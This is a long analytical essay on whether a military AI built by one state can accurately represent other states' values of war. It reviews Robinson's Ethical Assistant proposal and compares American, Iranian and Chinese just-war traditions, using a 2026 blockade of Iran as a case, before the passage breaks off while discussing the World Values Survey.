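# Can an AI system built by one state represent another state's values?

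## The proposal for a military ethical assistant that models other states

Before a government sends warships to a disputed coast or cuts off a rival's trade, its planners have to decide whether the action fits the values their own country professes. They also have to guess how people abroad, who may have different ideas about right and wrong in war, will interpret it and respond. AI systems could help with both judgments. The second is difficult in a particular way, because the people who build such a system usually belong to one of the states involved, and they decide what it contains about the others.

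*An Ethically Assisted Future*, by Commander Aaron Robinson, proposes a military AI system that models other states, which he calls an Ethical Assistant. The paper is a forecast, and he did not build the system. He wrote it for the US Naval War College's ten-month *Graduate Certificate in Ethics and Emerging Military Technology*, which requires each student to produce a mentored paper on an original topic. The views are his own and not Navy policy. The paper is undated, but the latest document it cites is a Pentagon memorandum of 26 May 2021, so it probably dates from the middle of that year.

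Robinson starts from the view that strategy exists to protect a society's way of life and its values. On this view, a state that wins a war by giving up its principles has harmed itself in a way no enemy could have by force. He adds that modern operations leave commanders little time to reflect, so they need to do most of their ethical thinking before the fighting starts.

The paper opens with an invented disaster. On 30 June 2031, about 60 fishing boats head for an American destroyer, the USS Pride of America, in waters that both China and Vietnam claim. Their lights blind the bridge crew. The Americans cannot believe that the boats are acting without the Chinese military's knowledge, and when the ship's drones lose their network connection minutes later, the captain assumes a sophisticated attack and switches on the automated defences. They sink 37 boats, and 753 people die. But fishermen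 commonly use lights at night, and an error in the ship's encryption update had disconnected the drones. A secret Chinese inquiry reportedly finds that a regional naval commander took bribes from clandestine fishing operations, and finds no link to the leadership. Robinson offers the story as a case of a navy losing sight of the values it exists to defend, but it illustrates the danger of a bad model of another country at least as well.

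### What goes in and what comes out

Robinson describes the Ethical Assistant as a counsellor that advises only on whether a proposed course of action, the end it serves and the state's ethics are consistent. The strategist supplies her ethical values, which Robinson ranks as the most vital input once the system exists. She also supplies her objectives and limits, such as how much collateral damage she will accept from a strike, or whether she would tolerate famine in a third country. The system adds data on the effects of military action and a range of likely responses from adversaries, allies and neutral states.

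Strategists can disagree even about their own country's values. The proposal describes one American who thinks the country's identity lies in opposing empire and defending government by consent, and another who finds it in individual opportunity within a free market. The first would want a warning about any objective that pushed the United States into an imperial role. The second might accept more ambitious aims. If American strategists can differ this much about their own country, a short statement of "Iranian values" drafted in Washington deserves some suspicion.

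The system has two components that run in parallel. One projects the outcomes of a given strategy, largely by machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following programmed rules. Every action provokes counteractions, so the possible sequences of moves multiply endlessly. To handle this, Robinson suggests Monte Carlo Tree Search, which samples the sequences and explores the more promising ones in depth. The other component checks whether each projected outcome achieves the stated objectives and agrees with the state's values.

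In his example of removing a power plant from an adversary's grid, the system has to estimate the deaths each method of attack would cause, the short- and long-term effects of the lost electricity, and what local people would do to cope. It needs these estimates before it can check the strike against the wider strategy and the declared values.

The ethical standard comes partly from a structure that designers write from the top down, and partly from the norms revealed by a society's conduct, which machine learning extracts from data. Where the structure's aspirations differ from that conduct, Robinson would consult a selected crowd of contributors to narrow the gap.

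The system shows the strategist a range of probable and possible effects and flags the decision points where her plan is most likely to stray from her values. It keeps monitoring once the operation begins, and later versions might suggest alternatives. Robinson insists that Ethical Assistants should be unable to direct actions and that the human must make and take responsibility for the decision.

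### Why it needs other people's ethics

The design includes foreign values because projecting a strategy's outcome requires some account of what other people will do. In a possible clash with Iran, Robinson wants to weigh letting food and fuel through, which might win over the population in time, against cutting off all trade, which might bring a faster military result. The comparison depends on what Iranians care about. For mainland Southeast Asia, he would combine separate algorithms for Vietnam, Laos, Cambodia, Thailand and Myanmar. Within each country, he would treat the people and the government separately, since governments differ in how they see their own legitimacy and vulnerabilities.

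Robinson's ideal assistant is aligned with the state that builds it and also has "an equally valid ethical construct of adversaries, allies, and neutral actors". An ethical construct, or national ethical framework, is the set of values, rules and ways of justifying action that someone attributes to a state. Robinson never defines "equally valid", but he probably means equally accurate. The model of Iran should be as true to Iran as the model of America is to America, which is a severe standard when the builders have lived in only one of the two countries. The phrase could also mean that Chinese or Iranian ethics have the same moral standing as American ethics, but that is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, where he wants the United States to hold the moral high ground and the assistant to reflect the values of American society.

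The design depends on the difference between representing a value and endorsing it. Representing a value means correctly stating what others hold and how they reason from it, while endorsing it means acting on it as one's own. An American Ethical Assistant would endorse American values, in the sense that it scores every outcome against them, and would represent everyone else's. In Robinson's description, one component uses the foreign frameworks to make forecasts, and the other then applies an ethical test based on the values of the state that built the system.

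He comes closest to explaining how to include those frameworks in a passage on three countries. He argues that just as designers can build an assistant around different schools of ethics, they can build one that accounts for the differences between "US, Iranian, or Chinese ethical constructs". A strategist who reasons from just war theory, the Western tradition on when to go to war and how to fight, could compare Western and Islamic interpretations and use the overlap to choose targets, shape information operations or help end a conflict. He thinks China calls for much more nuance, partly because knowing the minds of the Communist Party is different from knowing the opinions of the Chinese people.

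Robinson raises an engineering problem that he does not apply to foreign states. He thinks one assistant can serve two organisations that rank the same values differently, with small changes to the weights. But two organisations with different ethical frameworks would most likely need distinct systems, because a change of framework means revaluing large parts of the data. For example, one might be utilitarian, judging acts by their total consequences for well-being, while the other follows an ethics of care, which starts from responsibilities within particular relationships. If Iranian or Chinese thinking about war differs from American thinking in structure as well as emphasis, then by Robinson's reasoning an American assistant could not hold it as a module with adjusted weights and would need something like a second assistant inside the first.

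Robinson recognizes the main danger and writes that designers and strategists must "vigilantly avoid projecting US values and decision-making onto other actors". Intelligence analysts call this error mirror imaging, the assumption that a foreign actor reasons as the analyst would and holds the same values. He also sees that vigilance may not be enough, because the humans who design each assistant put into it "what they believe about other humans and what they believe about themselves". Elsewhere he has designers take account of the strategist's perspective, her state's perspective, and "their interpretation of other actors' perspectives", so the assistant's model of Iran is an American interpretation of Iran.

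Robinson describes China and Russia as regimes whose larger concern is control, which need to keep their people only satisfied enough not to revolt, and which can ignore the effects of their ethical choices until that point. Whether or not this is fair, it is an outsider's account, and a programmer who used it as a specification would build a model of the Chinese government with interests but hardly any ethics. As safeguards, Robinson proposes a large and diverse design team, auditable methods and several competing assistants. The team he lists, which he says is incomplete, has experts in military operations, the environment, politics, society and ethics, but he does not ask for anyone from the state whose values the system is supposed to model.

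### The invasion of Iraq as a worked example

Robinson uses the 2003 American invasion of Iraq to illustrate what the assistant might produce. The US government argued that Iraq's subterfuge over weapons of mass destruction violated the international community's values, and that the terrorist group Al Qaeda might use the weapons against the West. An assistant built to value laws and treaties would have compared the case with earlier ones and flagged as inconsistent that the United States and the United Nations had not intervened over previous uses of chemical weapons, as in the Iran–Iraq war. It would then have listed the values the invasion would really display to the world, which were concern for the safety of America and its allies and for a Western-dominated economic order that relied on Middle Eastern oil. Robinson thinks this would not have ruled out the war but would have pressed President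 Bush to be clear about how those motives related to the democracy and human rights he was also promoting.

During the occupation, the assistant would have warned against barring all members of the Baath Party, Saddam Hussein's ruling party, from government, because the ban presumed guilt and because of what it would drive people to do to support their families. It would have identified the weeks after the regime's collapse and the handover from military to civilian control as the moments that would shape the new institutions. It would also have noticed that American raids, though tactically successful, were regenerating the forces they targeted.

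Robinson concedes that these moments are apparent in hindsight. He wrote the warnings himself some eighteen years later, knowing which decisions had gone badly, so the example illustrates a useful output but gives no evidence that a machine could have produced it in 2002. He notes that many prominent people did object at the time, and that others often dismissed them as partisan. He expects the assistant to avoid this because it has no agenda beyond helping the strategist, which is hard to reconcile with his remark about designers' beliefs.

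The example is also lopsided, because most of the findings concern the United States' inconsistency, motives and double standard. When he turns to other governments, he mostly asks questions, such as what Russia would do in the Security Council. He would have the designers concentrate on Israel, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Iran, and he wonders whether they would have captured the role of the Iraqi Kurds. He mentions Iraqis' anger at the treatment of women and families but does not describe the values behind it. He never says what an Iranian or Russian construct would have contained in 2003, or which warning it would have changed.

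### Predicting, explaining and advising

"Representing another state's values" can mean at least three jobs, and Robinson's proposal needs all of them at one point or another.

Robinson's forecasting component has to predict conduct, such as whether Iran will retaliate, negotiate or wait if the US Navy stops fuel shipments. The prediction can be checked against events, and a system can get it right without any understanding of Iranian values. Robinson distinguishes ethical frameworks from theories of international relations such as realism, which explains what states do by power and security. A forecaster could apply realism to Iran and do quite well without considering what any Iranian thinks is just.

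To compare Islamic and Western ideas of just war, the system has to explain the reasons that Iranian officials or clerics would recognise as their own, and give each reason the importance they would. Such an explanation is harder to check than a forecast because no event confirms it. A good explanation also doesn't guarantee a good forecast, because governments sometimes depart from their principles, as the proposal for an Ethical Assistant assumes the American government does.

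Advice is probably the hardest of the three jobs and the easiest to fake with a fluent speech. Robinson hopes that future designers will embed many ethical structures in one system to explore strategies between adversaries. This requires the system to reason as the simulated side's own advisers would. An adviser in Tehran facing an unprecedented situation must extend the framework to decide which concession would count as betrayal, which risk honour requires, and what the leadership could defend to its public afterwards. The system must reason from those values as if it endorsed them during the exercise, and stop when it goes back to advising Washington.

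### A false belief, or a true one badly encoded

A model of another state can be wrong because its designers hold false beliefs about that state or because they encode true beliefs incorrectly. The crew of the Pride of America, for example, falsely believed that boats in those waters must be acting with the Chinese military's knowledge. Robinson observes that Chinese theorists have not embraced the Western division between *jus ad bellum*, when it is right to go to war, and *jus in bello*, how one may fight it. Designers might know this and still make an encoding error by giving the Chinese model two separate fields because the American model has two.

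*M&S for T&E Guidance 3.0*, from DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, makes nearly the same distinction when it separates verification from validation. Verification compares a simulation with its developer's specifications. If the developer expects it to add two numbers, the tester checks that it does. Validation compares the simulation with the real world or the real threat. Verification can catch a true belief that was badly encoded, provided someone wrote the belief down, but it can't catch a false belief. Software that treats every fishing boat near China as a naval auxiliary would pass verification if its specification required exactly that.

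Validation also depends on what a model is used for. Youngblood, writing on defence simulation, quotes an official definition that ties a model's accuracy to its intended uses, and DOT&E requires new checks and accreditation for each new use. A good record of forecasting Iranian naval movements would therefore not justify trusting the same model's account of Iranian motives.

Someone would have to validate the assistant's model of another state's values. Under DoD Instruction 5000.61 (2024), the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on how American military simulations represent "non-U.S. forces and capabilities". An intelligence agency can count ships and estimate the range of a missile, but it has no comparable way to measure a conception of honour. If the same arrangement covered values, Americans would be checking one American interpretation of a foreign state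 against another.

### From Robinson's design to language models

Robinson had in mind a purpose-built system, with an ethical structure written by designers and data selected by experts. GPT-3, an early large language model, appears only in a footnote, as the author of a newspaper article. The systems that people now build to represent other nations, including government tools for crisis simulation, are based on GPT-3's successors.

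A large language model is an AI system that developers train on a very large body of text to predict the next piece of text. It learns, for example, that "Paris" is likely to follow "the capital of France is". If the text includes enough speeches, sermons and news reports, the model also learns patterns in how people argue about war. Developers then train it further to follow instructions. More recently, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they have made significant gains with techniques that let a system use more computing power on intermediate steps before it gives a final answer.

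With such a model, nobody has to write an Iranian construct. A planner can ask how an official in Tehran would see a blockade, and the model will answer from whatever its training text contained about Iran, regardless of who wrote it or in what language. If she asks whether a blockade is wrong without naming a country's point of view, the model will usually answer that too. A model's default values are the moral and political answers it gives when nobody has told it whose view to take.

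Two common ways to move a model off its defaults are persona prompts and fine-tuning. A persona prompt is an instruction, such as "You are a Chinese national", that the user places before the question. It affects only the conversation in which it appears and leaves the model itself unchanged. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on selected examples, such as several thousand answers that Chinese respondents gave to a survey. It alters the numerical settings inside the model, so the change outlasts the conversation. With a persona prompt, the user asks the model to represent a group's values. Fine-tuning can shift the answers the model gives when nobody mentions a nationality, which is about the most that "endorsing a value" can mean for a machine.

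Using a language model changes where the designers' beliefs enter the system. An auditor of Robinson's system could in principle open the ethical structure and read its entry on Iran, and Robinson makes such traceability a condition of trust. A language model has no such entry, and the beliefs come from the people who wrote the training text, the developers who selected it, the people whose judgments guided later training, and the officer who types the prompt and decides what "Iranian" means. The two failures also become hard to tell apart. When a language model misdescribes Iranian ethics, testers have no written specification to compare it with, so they may not know whether the model learned something false from the training text or learned the right material but the prompt failed to bring it out. They also need an independent account of what Iranians hold before they can call the description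 wrong.

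## What American, Iranian and Chinese ethics of war say

Checking a machine's account of Iranian ethics requires an account from another source. Between them, the United States, Iran and China have treaties, military manuals, scripture, legal opinions, Party texts and more than two thousand years of commentary on war, and a designer could load most of this material into a model quite quickly. Representing a country's ethics becomes difficult where the texts disagree, or where the people in charge stop following them.

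### The American framework

American military ethics descends from just war theory, a body of Christian and later secular argument about when killing in war is permissible. In the thirteenth century Thomas Aquinas set three conditions for a just war: a ruler with the authority to wage it, a just cause and a right intention. Later writers added that war must be a last resort, have a reasonable chance of success and promise more good than harm. These conditions make up *jus ad bellum*.

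*Jus in bello* has two main rules. Discrimination, which lawyers call distinction, forbids targeting civilians. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. A designer could easily confuse this rule with proportionality in *jus ad bellum*, which compares the harm of the whole war with the good it is supposed to achieve. A war can be proportionate in that sense even if many of the air strikes in it violate the *jus in bello* rule.

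Orthodox just war theory treats whether a war is just and whether it is fought justly as separate questions. Soldiers are criminals if they shoot prisoners, even in a just war, but not if they fight for an aggressor and follow the rules of war. The philosopher Michael Walzer defended this position in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), and Jeff McMahan attacked it in *Killing in War* (2009). McMahan thinks that people who fight for an unjust cause have no moral right to kill those resisting them, even if the law doesn't punish them for it. American philosophers therefore disagree about whether the two questions are separate, although outsiders often treat the separation as the defining feature of Western thinking.

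The Defense Department follows the orthodox view. Its *Law of War Manual*, which its lawyers issued in 2015 and have since revised, applies the rules of combat to both sides regardless of whose cause is just, and bases them on military necessity, humanity, proportionality, distinction and honour. The manual sets out the law, but an American may think ethics demands more. The US Catholic bishops did in 1983, when they gave nuclear deterrence only strictly conditional acceptance while their government treated it as the foundation of national defence.

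The department also has five principles for AI, under which its systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Most of them concern how people build and control the machine. In Robinson's reading, "equitable" comes closest to a moral position on war, because it requires an Ethical Assistant to be open about how much weight it gives one group of human lives relative to another. The assistant would have to disclose, for example, how it weighs an Iranian civilian against an American sailor. Just war theory cannot supply that figure, because its rule against "excessive" harm does not specify a ratio.

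### Iranian law of war and the power to suspend it

Iran's constitution makes Twelver Shi'ism the state religion. Twelver Shi'is believe that the twelfth Imam, the last of the Prophet's divinely guided successors, went into hiding in the ninth century and will return. Classical jurists distinguished offensive jihad, which extends Islamic rule, from defensive jihad, which repels an attack. Most held that only the Imam or his appointee could launch an offensive jihad, so nobody can lawfully launch one while he is hidden. Defensive jihad needs no such permission and is a duty for those able to fight.

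Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, who founded the Islamic Republic, kept this restriction in his legal handbook. His successor, Ali Khamenei, loosened it. In a published answer to a follower's question, he thought a ruling jurist was allowed to order offensive jihad if the interests of Muslims required it. The two supreme leaders who ran the Islamic Republic for its first 47 years therefore differed on who may start a war. A model that treats "the Shi'i doctrine of jihad" as a single position represents one leader's view and omits the other's.

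The Qur'an (2:190) commands believers to fight those who fight them and not to transgress. Jurists listed people whom fighters must spare, usually women, children and the old. Al-Muhaqqiq al-Hilli, a thirteenth-century authority whose manual Shi'i seminaries still teach, allowed sieges and catapults but forbade poison, though he noted that some of his colleagues only disapproved of it. Robinson argues that the Islamic and Western traditions interpret just war in relatively close ways, especially on conduct in war, because they share a historical and religious lineage. This is a fair description of how they protect non-combatants, but the traditions are less alike on who can set a rule aside.

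The doctrine at issue is *maslahat*, usually translated as expediency or public interest. In January 1988 Khomeini wrote to Khamenei, then president, that Islamic government is one of Islam's primary ordinances and takes precedence over others, including prayer, fasting and pilgrimage. The state could therefore suspend a religious rule when the interests of Islam and the country demanded it. A month later Khomeini created a council, now called the Expediency Council, to settle such conflicts. That July he accepted a ceasefire with Iraq after years of promising to fight until victory, and compared the decision to drinking poison.

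An American lawyer will recognise the idea that an emergency can override ordinary rules, and Walzer allows a state facing annihilation to break the rules of war in a "supreme emergency". Anyone could try to identify such an emergency, whereas Khomeini gave the holder of an office the power to decide when the interest of the system outweighs the rule.

The example of restraint that Iranian officials cite most often also comes from the war with Iraq. Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian soldiers and civilians from 1983, and Iranian officials say Khomeini refused on religious grounds to retaliate with chemical weapons. The old ban on poison gave him a basis for refusing. Sceptics reply that Iran had no chemical weapons to use for most of the war. Iran later told the organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention that it had developed a capability near the end of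 the fighting, had not used it, and had ended the programme after the ceasefire. Some American officials alleged that Iran did use gas, but the public evidence is weak. The restraint was probably real, but developing the weapons at all is hard to reconcile with an absolute religious ban and is consistent with a rule that the leadership was prepared to reconsider.

### The nuclear fatwa after Ali Khamenei

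A fatwa is a qualified jurist's opinion on a point of religious law. The fatwa foreign governments know best is Ali Khamenei's ruling against nuclear weapons, from the early 2000s. In August 2005 Iran formally cited it at the International Atomic Energy Agency as a prohibition on producing, stockpiling and using nuclear weapons (Goldberg, *Could Iran legalize nuclear bombs?*, 2026). Anyone building a model of Iranian values before 2026 would have had to include this ruling.

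Joint US and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei on 28 February 2026, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him in March. How much the son governs is unclear. *Iran's ayatollah pushes the nuclear limits* (Isfahani, 2026) notes that no independently verified photograph, recording or video of him has appeared since the strikes. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026), a group of military, clerical and civilian figures has made the decisions. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran FM reveals security committee led nuclear talks* reported in July that the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, had never met him. But officials still invoke his authority. In early December, the country's nuclear chief said the leader had not permitted any nuclear talks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's Ayatollah Mojtaba Khamenei gives no permission for nuclear talks*.

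Iranian officials have cast doubt on the ruling since its author died. State television was still celebrating it in July, when Press TV's *Imam Khamenei's historic fatwa against nuclear weapons through lens of civilization-building jurisprudence* (2026) traced it to Qur'anic principles of justice and humanity. On 22 November, by Goldberg's account, Brigadier General Mohammad Jafar Asadi said that rulings on the manufacture of nuclear bombs may change with circumstances, but added that he was not a jurist and that only qualified jurists could decide. Then Araghchi told the American commentator Tucker Carlson that there was "no fatwa anymore", in the words of Hindustan Times' *'No fatwa anymore'* (2026). Press TV's *War, sanctions, talks* (2026) describes him defending a peaceful nuclear programme in the same interview.

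Araghchi's remark has some support in Shi'i law. A fatwa guides the followers of the jurist who issued it, while a ruler's decree binds everyone in the state. Most Shi'i authorities do not let people start following a jurist after he dies, though his existing followers may usually keep to his opinions if a living jurist approves. So a fatwa can lose much of its force without anyone repealing it. The new leader is the obvious person to issue a replacement, but a fatwa carries only as much weight as its author's scholarship. *Why Tehran Is Suddenly Building Mojtaba Khamenei's Religious Credentials* (Oghbai, 2026), written for an exile opposition group, describes a clerical establishment that is still building his scholarly credentials.

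As of December 2026, Iran's government no longer claims that the fatwa is in force, but no jurist with authority over the state has publicly issued one permitting nuclear weapons. An AI system meant to represent Iran's values would therefore be inaccurate if it recorded nuclear weapons as either forbidden or permitted, and leaving the question out would omit an argument that Iranians are still having. Ali Larijani, then an adviser to Khamenei, warned in April 2025 that an attack could force Iran to build nuclear weapons despite the prohibition. So even while the ban stood, a model that recorded it was wrong if it left out the conditions under which officials expected to abandon it.

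### Righteous war in China

The Chinese term *yi zhan* means righteous or just war. *The Art of War Corpus and Chinese Just War Ethics* (2012) traces the term from the Confucian philosopher Mencius, in the fourth century BC, to Mao Zedong, who revived it, and on to the phrase *zhengyi zhanzheng*, which is still in use. But Mencius and Mao meant quite different things by *yi zhan*.

Mencius thought that the rulers of the previous age had fought no righteous wars. He argued that a superior wages a punitive war against a subordinate, and that rulers of equal rank may not punish one another. For Mencius, a righteous war removes a ruler who torments his own people. Their reaction shows whether the war was righteous, and the invading army's conduct is also evidence. When the state of Qi invaded its neighbour Yan, Mencius told the king of Qi that the people of Yan had met his army with baskets of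 food because they hoped for rescue. If the king then killed their elders and pulled down their temples, he would lose any claim to be a rescuer, and other states would have reason to march against him.

In *On Protracted War* (1938), Mao divided wars into progressive ones, which are just, and those that impede progress, which are unjust. In the same lectures he said the Communists had no use for the "asinine ethics" of Duke Xiang of Song, who lost a battle in 638 BC because he refused to attack an enemy still crossing a river. Mao's armies did have strict rules, which required soldiers to pay for what they damaged, take nothing from the peasants and treat prisoners decently. He justified these rules largely by the army's dependence on popular support, which is a weaker reason to treat people well when the army doesn't need their support.

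Robinson claims that Chinese theorists have not embraced the division between *jus ad bellum* and *jus in bello*, based on Godehardt's working paper *The Chinese Meaning of Just War* (2008). That paper treats traditional just war thinking as a neglected aid to understanding China's foreign policy. However, *The Art of War Corpus and Chinese Just War Ethics* finds ideas analogous to both concepts in premodern military writing, above all in the *Seven Military Classics*, the standard military texts of imperial China from 1078.

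Both could be right, because finding rules about when to fight and rules about how to fight does not show that anyone thought the two were independent. Mencius had views on when and how to fight, and he let them affect each other. The stronger claim, that the two sets of rules are independent and an aggressor's soldier can fight blamelessly, is harder to find in Mencius and is nearly the opposite of what Mao taught.

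AAPAE's *Recent "Just War" Commentaries in the People's Republic of China*, a survey from an Australian ethics association, lists a 2004 article in a Chinese military journal that presents the right to resort to war and the laws of war as two categories of Western theory. Chinese officers could evidently read about the distinction, though it was presented as foreign. Yet China had already accepted it in treaty law. In 1983 it joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that protects the victims of war regardless of what each side is fighting for. The United States and Iran signed the Protocol but never ratified it.

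The same Australian survey describes an article by Zhou Guiyin, who defended Chinese participation in the Korean War partly through *ren*, the Confucian virtue of benevolence or humanity. Robinson would be wary of this defence. He allows that the Confucian revival might reinforce some shared rules of conduct, but warns that it may be merely cover for gaining influence in Western societies. He may be partly right, but he does not raise the same doubt about American talk of freedom. If a designer treats one country's moral language as belief and the other's as propaganda, the resulting model will represent only one side as having ethics.

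### Whose values count as the state's

Iranians argued about nuclear weapons throughout autumn 2026. Isfahani reports that on 30 October Mohammad Javad Haj-Aliakbari, who leads Friday prayers in Tehran and chairs the council that nominates prayer leaders, called revising the nuclear doctrine "a national demand". A member of parliament wanted the leadership to authorise nuclear weapons as a deterrent. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's political, religious leaders shift positions to support nuclear weapons*, relaying the *New York Times*, reported that President Masoud Pezeshkian and former president Hassan Rouhani still favoured a peaceful programme. A former diplomat warned in the leading reformist newspaper that the rhetoric was making another war harder to prevent. The secretary of the Supreme National Security Council said no new decision had been made.

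"Iran's values" could mean the position of any of these speakers, or what the country's prisoners and exiles believe. It could also mean what most Iranians believe, which none of these speakers can settle. A state is an organisation, and it has values only in the sense that people within it hold them, argue over them and sometimes enforce them. Robinson partly concedes this when he supposes that each nation's framework is probably more complex than a single ethical structure. China's classical texts, Party theorists, officers and professors also differ. In *War, Peace, and China's Soft Power*, Bell reports hearing many Chinese intellectuals express the fear that foreign interference would plunge the country into civil war and poverty. That fear is usually attributed to their rulers, so on this point the Party and the people are less clearly divided than Robinson's distinction suggests. Bell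 also thought the fear was receding as China grew stronger, so any model of a state's values would need to specify the period it represents.

The usual reply is that a designer can rely on official doctrine without settling what the nation truly values. Doctrine is public, so anyone can compare the model with the text, and it changes slowly. Officers train on it, diplomats have to justify decisions in its terms, and even a government that doesn't believe its own doctrine will often avoid openly violating it, because that would be embarrassing. For two decades, a forecaster would have been right to predict that Iran would stop short of building a nuclear bomb and would cite religion as the reason.

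Official doctrine is the right thing to model for some purposes, such as predicting how a government will defend its actions at the United Nations. But doctrine is most stable in peacetime, when a crisis adviser is least needed. Isfahani describes a second Iranian limit, a cap of 2,000 kilometres on missile range. The government reaffirmed it days before the 2026 war. Within weeks Iran fired two missiles towards the base on Diego Garcia, about 4,000 kilometres away, and then denied doing so.

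An assistant's advice can also depend on whose account of Iranian values it is built on. Isfahani, who works for an exile opposition organisation, describes the regime as a "death cult" that values martyrdom and victory equally, so the fear of destruction hardly restrains it. He concludes that the United States and its allies should destroy it. The regional analysts in the *New York Times* report describe an Ali Khamenei who kept his nuclear intentions ambiguous because he hoped to deter attack without building the weapon. Depending on which account her assistant was built on, a strategist would read either that threats are useless or that Iran had been responding to them all along. She would not know which account it was, because either assistant could be labelled "Iranian values" and she would see only the label.

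So a designer has to specify whose views within a country the system models, and should choose according to the decision at hand. Robinson's case of a blockade requires modelling at least ordinary Iranians and the men who run the country. Whether letting goods through wins people over depends on how ordinary Iranians would feel about food arriving under an American guard, while whether cutting off all trade works faster depends on how much hardship their rulers would let them endure before giving way.

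### Food and fuel during a blockade of Iran

This was hypothetical when Robinson wrote. The US Navy first blockaded Iran's oil trade on 13 April 2026, lifted the blockade in June and reimposed it on 14 July, according to MarineLink's *US Cracks Down on Iran Oil Blockade, Threatening Action* (2026), a Reuters report. In November the American command warned that it might also stop ships that take on Iranian cargo at sea. Hilotin's *US blockade of Iran* (2026) gives Washington's two aims as cutting Iran's oil revenue and reducing its ability to threaten shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, and adds that much of Iran's food arrives by sea. Iran has imposed its own blockade by keeping the strait closed, and Press TV reports that Araghchi has offered to reopen it at once if the United States takes certain measures. In this situation, planners might ask whether to let food and fuel through to Iranian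 ports.

An American lawyer would put aside who started the war, ask whether the blockade itself is lawful, and conclude that food for civilians should pass. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 requires free passage for medical supplies and, subject to safeguards against diversion, for essential food for young children, pregnant women and new mothers. The Defense Department's manual allows a commander to starve enemy forces but prohibits starvation directed at civilians. The *San Remo Manual* (1994), an influential restatement of naval law by independent experts, prohibits a blockade whose sole purpose is to starve the population or whose harm to civilians would be excessive. It also requires the blockading side to let food through, after inspection, if civilians are running short.

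Fuel is a harder case because it powers tanks as well as hospital generators and water pumps. The United States counts objects that sustain an enemy's war effort, including oil, as military objectives, while many other governments and scholars define the category more narrowly. An American planner would therefore probably stop most of the fuel, but would have to estimate how that would affect the hospitals.

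Within Iran's official framework, the first question is who attacked whom. Araghchi speaks of wars "imposed" on the Iranian nation, which makes resistance, including enduring the shortages, a defensive duty. Shi'i tradition also holds a story that is in no legal code. In 680 the army of the caliph Yazid kept Husayn, the Prophet's grandson, and his family from the water of the Euphrates before killing him at Karbala, and Shi'is mourn the event every year. They also remember that Husayn's father Ali recaptured access to the same river from an enemy who had denied it to his men, and then let that enemy drink.

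If the United States blocked food, it would fit the role of Yazid almost exactly. If it let food through, it might still earn less gratitude than Robinson hopes, because many Iranians would see this as the least a decent enemy does. Al-Hilli's manual, however, permits a besieger to stop people from entering or leaving. A model trained only on the jurists would predict a milder reaction than one trained on the sermons.

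The framework also allows the leader to end the siege by deciding that the survival of the Islamic Republic requires concessions, as Khomeini did in 1988. Concessions that looked like betrayal then become a duty. It is unclear whether Mojtaba Khamenei has the standing to make that decision.

Followers of Mencius would be unlikely to accept the American blockade, because one state has no standing to punish its equal. They would also ask what the blockade is for. If the United States wants to punish a government for the sake of its people, it should feed them, and their welcome would count in its favour. Starving them would disprove its claim to be acting for them. A Maoist would call a blockade by an imperialist power unjust, even with an exemption for flour. A diplomat in Beijing would more likely talk about sovereignty and the United Nations Charter, and might also have in mind that China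 was the main buyer of Iranian oil.

None of the three traditions' official versions accepts the deliberate starvation of civilians, and all three states are parties to the 1949 Convention. The states' records are less reassuring. The United States named its 1945 campaign to mine Japanese waters Operation Starvation. In 1948 Chinese Communist forces besieged Changchun and stopped civilians from leaving, and by most estimates more than 100,000 of them died. Iran's closure of Hormuz obstructs a route by which its Gulf neighbours import much of their food.

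### Different weights and different structures

Some of these disagreements are only about weights, as when an American admiral and an American aid worker disagree over fuel. Suppose a machine scores each policy as

S = *a*M − *b*H,

where M is the expected military advantage, H is the expected harm to civilians, and *a* and *b* are the weights that a given country or person assigns to them. Raising *b* turns the admiral into the aid worker. A good part of the difference between Washington and Tehran over how much shortage is tolerable could probably fit in the same way.

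If an aggressor and its victim each run a blockade with the same M and the same H, the formula gives both blockades the same score for every value of *a* and *b*. A Maoist would condemn the aggressor's blockade and approve the victim's, so no adjustment of the weights can reproduce his judgment. The designer has to add the justice of the cause to the formula and decide whether it contributes points, multiplies the other terms or determines the verdict before any weighing begins.

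Mencius's view needs a different fix. For him, harm to civilians (H) counts against a blockade and is also evidence about whether the blockader's cause is what the blockader claims it is, so H affects the verdict in two ways. *Maslahat* needs one variable for the ruling now in force and another for who has the authority to change it. Iranian officials, for example, called the bomb forbidden in January 2026 but no longer did so in December. Without these variables, a designer could record this as a large fall in the weight Iranians put on the lives a bomb would take, even though that weight may not have changed.

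Even the American framework does not fit the formula. The principle of distinction prohibits targeting civilians, whatever the military advantage, but in the formula a large enough M outweighs every other term. An engineer would have to remove the forbidden options first and then apply the weights to the rest.

Some philosophers would call the difference between weights and structure superficial. They argue that nearly any moral theory can be rewritten as a ranking of outcomes if enough terms are added, including outcomes such as "an aggressor starves a city" or "a leader breaks his own ruling". They are largely right about verdicts, and a system that only has to forecast could use such a ranking. But only someone who already knows which terms to add can write it, and an American team that starts with M and H has no reason to think of Karbala or the rank of a jurist. The ranking also loses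 the order of the reasoning. An adviser in Tehran who wanted to let the food ships in on American terms would have to ask who may authorise the concession before asking how many people it would feed, and a simulated adviser that skipped the first question would sound like an American one.

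## Surveys, texts and experts as evidence of a nation's values

A designer can learn from a jurist's manual who may lawfully end a siege, but not how many Iranians still care what jurists think. That requires evidence about people, which designers usually get from opinion surveys, text that people in the country publish, or experts on the country.

### What the questionnaires contain

Most designers start with the World Values Survey, which social scientists launched in 1981 and repeat roughly every five years. National teams translate a common questionnaire of nearly 300 questions and each survey a minimum of about 1,200 adults, mostly face to face. The seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022 and included 3,036 people in China and 1,499 in Iran. Respondents rate how important God is in their lives, choose the qualities children should learn at home, and rate on a ten-point scale how justifiable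 acts such as divorce or taking a bribe are.

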